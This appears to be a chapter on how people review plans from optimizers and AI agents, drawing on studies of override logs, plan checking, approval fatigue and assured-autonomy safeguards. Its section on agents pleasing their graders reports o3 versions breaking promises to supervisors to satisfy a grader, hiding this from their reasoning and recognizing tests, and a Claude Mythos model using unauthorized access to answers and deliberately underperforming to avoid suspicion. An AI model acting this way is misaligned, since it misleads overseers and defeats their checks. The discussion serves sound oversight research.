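Scoring individuals on their overrides can also discourage useful ones. A dispatcher who reroutes trucks whenever a bridge looks unsafe may have a bad average for years before he prevents a disaster, and he may stop rerouting them to improve his score. It would be fairer to group overrides by reason and judge the safety ones separately, by whether the danger was plausible at the time.

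### Turning the override log into constraints

A log of overrides and their reasons can show what is missing from the planning model. If the workshop's owner changes 40 tables to 50 every week and writes "promised to a customer until June", an analyst can add a constraint of at least 50 tables that ends in June. If workers at Alibaba repeatedly switch to smaller boxes, the company could record which items fold so that the algorithm can use this information. A road that is closed for one day needs only an override, not a change to the model.

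Some common reasons for overriding a plan should not become constraints. If Zara's managers had written "too much stock left", an analyst might have added a rule that every store must sell all its stock. That rule would have built the managers' old habit into the planning model and reduced revenue. Adherence would still have improved, because the software would have recommended the price cuts that managers were already making. Training or a clearer screen is the better remedy.

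The most frequent override may not be the most important. If 200 overrides reveal a problem that costs 1 each time and five reveal one that costs 100 each time, the second costs more in total (500, compared with 200). Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, use this principle to find advice for workers in records of past decisions. Their algorithm looks for the single "if this happens, do that" rule that would most improve people's results if they followed it. In experiments with a virtual kitchen, people who received this advice did better than those who received none or received tips chosen by simpler methods. As they gained experience, they also found improvements that went beyond the tip. So a company can use its log to teach its staff as well as to correct the software.

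Once an override becomes a constraint, the log no longer shows how much profit it loses. If the planning model requires at least 50 tables, the software recommends 50 desks and 50 tables, the owner accepts, and nobody records that the rule lowers profit by 100. If the customer leaves in April, the workshop will keep making the extra tables until June. The company should store each new constraint with its reason, the name of someone who can confirm it, and a date to rerun the optimizer without it.

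## Reviewing plans written by AI agents

In the few experiments so far, people have missed many of the errors in AI agents' plans, even though these plans look much easier to review than an optimizer's plan with thousands of numbers. An agent's plan is usually a list of steps in ordinary language, such as "find the museum's prices" and "compare an annual pass with daily tickets", which a person can read in a minute.

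### A clearer display of the agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent shows its plan, then describes each action and saves screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

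In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get different prices.

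The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished work. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

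For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the agent's ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
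| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the new display, the same number as with the ordinary record. Accuracy rose slightly with the display because people rejected two fewer correct answers. The display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few cases, even the time saved on caught errors could be due to chance.

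The ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. A feasibility checker shows a similar tick, but only after doing the calculation itself.

### Editing plans that were already right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better if they can change an agent's plan. The researchers gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, with plans written by GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and some neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5.

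| Task | Original plan | Average after people could edit it (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

The three perfect plans could not score any higher, so their lower scores are partly due to the scale's upper limit. But only one of the three faulty plans improved, even though all three had room to.

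That plan put its two currency transactions in one step, although the tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, more than 80 percent trusted it on average, but it never worked for them. When people could edit it, the agent succeeded 10 to 13 percent of the time.

People who couldn't edit the plans trusted each of the three faulty ones between 79 and 97 percent of the time. This wasn't always a serious mistake, because the faulty credit card plan still led to the right result about three quarters of the time.

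Letting people watch the agent work and correct its actions helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that reviewing the plan alone would not have caught. The trip came out right for 22 or 23 percent of people who could make corrections, and for 3 to 6 percent of those who couldn't.

### Prompts that make people question a plan

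Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make reviewers think before judging AI-written work. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button.

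The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered "what if" accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked a button. People nevertheless rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful. Eifler and colleagues' participants were equally bad at judging which explanations improved their plans.

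A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result less clear. Ghosh and colleagues report that, in this analysis, looking for assumptions made people's judgements less accurate than having no prompt. They also report that people judged the faulty plans more accurately than the sound ones. Both findings are the reverse of the raw figures, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong judgements the wrong way round. If they did, the adjusted result would favour the prompt about assumptions, but the paper would need a correction before anyone relied on that result.

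### How developers do it at work

Software developers have more practice than most people at supervising AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code, by setting limits on it and working out the plan with it. They then monitored the agent as it ran and reviewed the finished code.

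The developers found agent-written code difficult to review and developed shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This resembles approving a bus plan because it passes the feasibility checker, since a test covers only what its author thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that the developers also treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, which is risky, as the trip to Japan shows.

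Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors went unnoticed because of the shortcuts. Still, the participants were experienced users who knew that agents make mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for oversight that is efficient rather than perfect.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers get worse with time. When an agent asks for permission again and again, they say, people stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue") and lose the skills they need to spot problems. Theirs is a position paper and draws mainly on research into older kinds of automation. Hour-long experiments can't measure how well someone reviews plans after they have already reviewed a thousand.

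### What carries over from optimizers

**Independent checks.** A program that adds up prices or looks for missing students works the same way whoever wrote the plan. In the paid consulting tasks described earlier, hidden programs tested AI-written plans against the client's real requirements and found many that broke them. That experiment measured the models, and nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers approve fewer bad plans when they have such a checker. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews work on agents up to August 2026. It finds that the evidence that agents can act in more settings is stronger than the evidence that anyone can independently verify the results. Zhu and Cai count only evidence from outside the model's own account as verification, which would exclude the green ticks.

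**Elicited requirements.** Researchers have tested eliciting requirements more than the other practices, but mostly with simulated people, such as the principals who discussed school schedules with an agent. Studies with real people suggest that their requirements are harder to elicit. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, some participants changed what they wanted after seeing the agent's work, for instance by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. Three noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One preferred to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. An agent couldn't have learned these preferences by asking at the start, because the participants had not yet faced the choice.

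No experiment seems to have tested whether people review an agent's plan better when they can see what the alternatives would cost, though one would be easy to run. Suppose aquarium passes save a family 150 dollars if it visits at weekends and 60 dollars if it visits on weekdays. An agent that reports only the 150 dollars has assumed weekend visits, a choice the family should make. Showing the figure for each alternative would also help the reviewer see which assumptions are worth checking. For example, if residents and visitors paid nearly the same price, the agent's guess about where the family lived would hardly matter.

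**Partial trials.** An agent can work on a copy of a database, or process ten invoices before processing a thousand. In the closest experiment, by He and colleagues, people saw the result of each action before allowing the next. This clearly improved the final result on only one of the six tasks, and unlike UPS's trial at a small center, it did not test a plan on part of a system.

**Scored overrides.** A study by He and colleagues compared edited plans with the originals and found that people often made good plans worse, as forecasters do when they make small changes to forecasts. But the researchers knew the right answers, which a company usually doesn't. Zalando tested its managers' discounts by ignoring a random share of them. No company appears to have published a similar trial of people's changes to an agent's plans. A company could run one on small customer refunds, but it would be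 reckless to randomly ignore engineers' objections to deleting a database.

### An agent can learn to please its grader

An optimizer searches for the plan that scores best on the objective someone wrote down, regardless of whether people will approve it. If the workshop's owner rejects the plan for 60 desks and 40 tables, the optimizer will produce it again tomorrow unless she changes the planning model. It can exploit a loose constraint, as in Louisville, but it does so whether or not anyone is checking.

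An AI agent has written instructions too, but its training determines how it acts on them. In one common kind of training, a grader (a program or another model) scores the agent's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent may learn to aim for high scores instead of doing what its developers or users want. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what those people want.

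Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, then further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

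| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Later versions also tended to side with the grader more in tests of coding style, but their behavior changed much less in other conflicts, such as those between users and developers.

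These were unfinished versions of a model, so the percentages don't describe any product. A human reviewer also differs from a training grader, and the experiment didn't test whether the models would write misleading plans to get them approved. But the results give reviewers a reason to worry about misleading plans from AI agents that they don't have with optimizers. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

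Partial trials are weaker evidence for such a model than for an optimizer, which treats a trial route like any other. Some models in Højmark and colleagues' tests recognized that they were being tested and chose their answers accordingly, so an agent might behave well in a trial and differently afterwards. Training could also produce more plausible but faulty plans if careless reviewers approve them and those approvals count as successes. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop of this kind, in which developers train models on people's responses.

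### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When an analyst reruns the optimizer to explain why a plan doesn't have 70 desks, the answer comes from the same calculation that produced the plan. An AI agent can answer immediately and fluently, but its answer is more text from the same model and may not describe what led to the plan.

In one set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader's wishes in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases, but acted to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in some cases they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it, and a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed those cases.

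A reviewer can apply the optimizer's test by changing the facts and asking for the plan again. Suppose an agent recommends a timber supplier and gives the supplier's low price as the reason. The reviewer can raise that price above a competitor's and run the agent again without showing it the earlier answer. An agent can give different answers to the same question, so the reviewer should repeat this several times. If the agent recommends the same supplier in ten runs out of ten, price was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one. This takes more work than reading the agent's explanation, but it tests whether price affects the recommendation.

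### No limit to compare with, and less for the reviewer to add

The workshop's planning model has a proven limit of 3,600 on profit. But if the owner asks an AI agent to "make the workshop more profitable", the agent might suggest a second shift, higher prices or a new kind of chair. Nobody has defined the set of possible plans, so there is no optimality gap, and the owner can't tell whether a plan that earns 4,000 is excellent or mediocre.

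A reviewer could ask other agents for rival plans. A better plan would show that the first was not the best, but failing to get one would be only weak evidence that the first was the best, especially if the agents are copies of one model and all miss the same idea.

The reviewer may also have less to add. In the field experiments on overriding, people tended to help when they had information that the algorithm lacked, such as what suppliers had told a buyer of car parts. An agent that reads the buyer's email and talks to the suppliers might have this information too, which would give the buyer less reason to override it. This is a prediction, as no trial has yet compared the value of people's overrides under weaker and stronger models.

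Some knowledge will remain with the reviewer for longer. The person who preferred the aquarium's weekend price was deciding what the question meant, which a better search could not have settled. An agent might guess such preferences from past choices, but it would still be guessing about a choice the person had never faced.

### Asking the agent for something checkable

A company can avoid many of these problems by asking the agent for something people can check without trusting the agent. The clearest example is a machine-checked proof. A language model can write a proof in Lean, the theorem-checking program mentioned earlier, and Lean then verifies every step. The check is just as reliable if the model was trying to please someone or gave a dishonest account of how it found the proof. The reviewer only has to read the theorem's statement and assumptions to make sure the model proved the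 right thing.

For routes and rosters, the agent can write a planning model and leave the search to an optimizer that supplies a certificate. The reviewer can then inspect the written objective and constraints, although AI-written planning models often contain errors.

Another option is to ask for a short rule. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has language models repeatedly rewrite a program while an automatic test scores each version. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes how Google used the system to find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can't take another job, so its memory goes to waste. The rule is meant to prevent this.

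Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score for that job is:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

The machine with the highest score is preferred. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.

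| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The rule ranks machine A higher because machine B would be left with only 2 processors for 72 gigabytes of memory, much of which might then go unused.

Google tested the rule in a simulator before using it in all its data centers, where it has recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The company preferred the rule to a neural network trained by trial and error because it performed better and engineers could read it, fix it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. They could approve one line of arithmetic instead of reviewing millions of job assignments.

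A readable rule isn't necessarily the best possible one, and Google only compared its new rule with the one it used before. Engineers who can read a rule may also troubleshoot it with too much confidence, as happened at Tapestry, but with a simulator they can test a doubt before acting on it. The bigger limitation is that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score. Google could score rules by counting wasted memory, but a hospital that wants a plan for merging two departments has no program that can score the candidates, and a short rule would not be an adequate plan.

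### Assured autonomy

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using operations research to govern agents that place orders, route vehicles or run warehouses. It argues that an agent needs more written structure as it gains more freedom to act, and calls this the "autonomy paradox". People would spend less time approving individual plans and more time designing the limits agents work within.

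In Dai and colleagues' scheme, an AI system proposes an action and separate software must certify that the action meets hard constraints and risk limits. If the action breaks a constraint, the software can correct it or switch to a safer policy. The software should not simply be another language model. Dai and colleagues call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard because the second model often has the same data and blind spots as the first.

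Before the agent gets any authority, its owners stress-test its decision rule by searching for the conditions that would hurt it most. Mathematically, they choose the decision whose worst expected cost is lowest:

minimize over decisions: the maximum, over plausible conditions, of the expected cost

Suppose a shop expects demand for either 100 or 150 units. Each unsold unit costs the shop 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs it 4. The shop thinks the chance of high demand is 10 percent, but it could plausibly be as high as 30 percent.

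| Units ordered | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 30% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 140 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 150 | 45 | 35 | 45 |

An agent that trusted the 10 percent estimate would order 100. Ordering 140 does best in the stress test. It costs 20 more than ordering 100 if the estimate is right and 20 less if the chance is really 30 percent. Someone still has to decide which conditions count as plausible. If the true chance were 60 percent, ordering 140 would cost 40 on average and ordering 150 only 20.

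Once the agent is working, software monitors it for warning signs, such as orders to suppliers that swing more widely than customers' demand. If a warning sign crosses a threshold, the system restricts the agent or switches to a simple ordering rule. If the problem persists, a person has to authorize further actions. This could reduce approval fatigue, since people would see only the exceptions instead of every order, but it would also leave them less practised at handling those exceptions.

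Dai and colleagues present a design and a research agenda but did not test the whole scheme. The nearest evidence comes from a simulation in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had AI agents run the supply chain in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which small changes in demand tend to grow into wild swings in orders. Agents based on models such as GPT-5 kept costs down and overcame the swings. Long and colleagues caution that success depended on the model, the limits on the agents, the data they shared and the wording of their instructions. Written limits therefore seem to help, at least in a game whose rules everyone knows.

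### Why a wrong specification survives

Suppose the workshop's owner adopts all of these safeguards, but nobody has told any of the programs that she promised a customer 50 tables. A plan for only 40 tables can still be approved, because each safeguard compares the plan with the written requirements, which don't include the promise.

Adding checkers doesn't help catch a missing constraint if their authors all worked from the same document that omits it. The stress test changes the numbers in the planning model but doesn't add the missing constraint, and a fallback rule can omit it too. *Artificial Intelligence and Operations* (Dai and Swaminathan, 2026) gives a similar warning about product design, where engineers must check AI proposals against safety and regulatory requirements that the objective may leave out.

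The safeguards can even make the mistake more harmful. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a system with predictable behaviour can "scale misspecification faster" if its fixed rules are wrong. A workshop that plans once a week will make one bad plan before the customer complains, but an agent that accepts orders and schedules work every minute could repeat the mistake hundreds of times, and each decision would pass its checks.

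AI agents have one advantage over optimizers in that they can read documents. An agent with access to the workshop's correspondence could find the letter in which the customer confirms the order for 50 tables, ask the owner whether the promise still holds, and add the constraint with the letter as its source. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents find such things without being told what to look for. If the owner made the promise over the phone and wrote nothing down, the agent would have to ask her.
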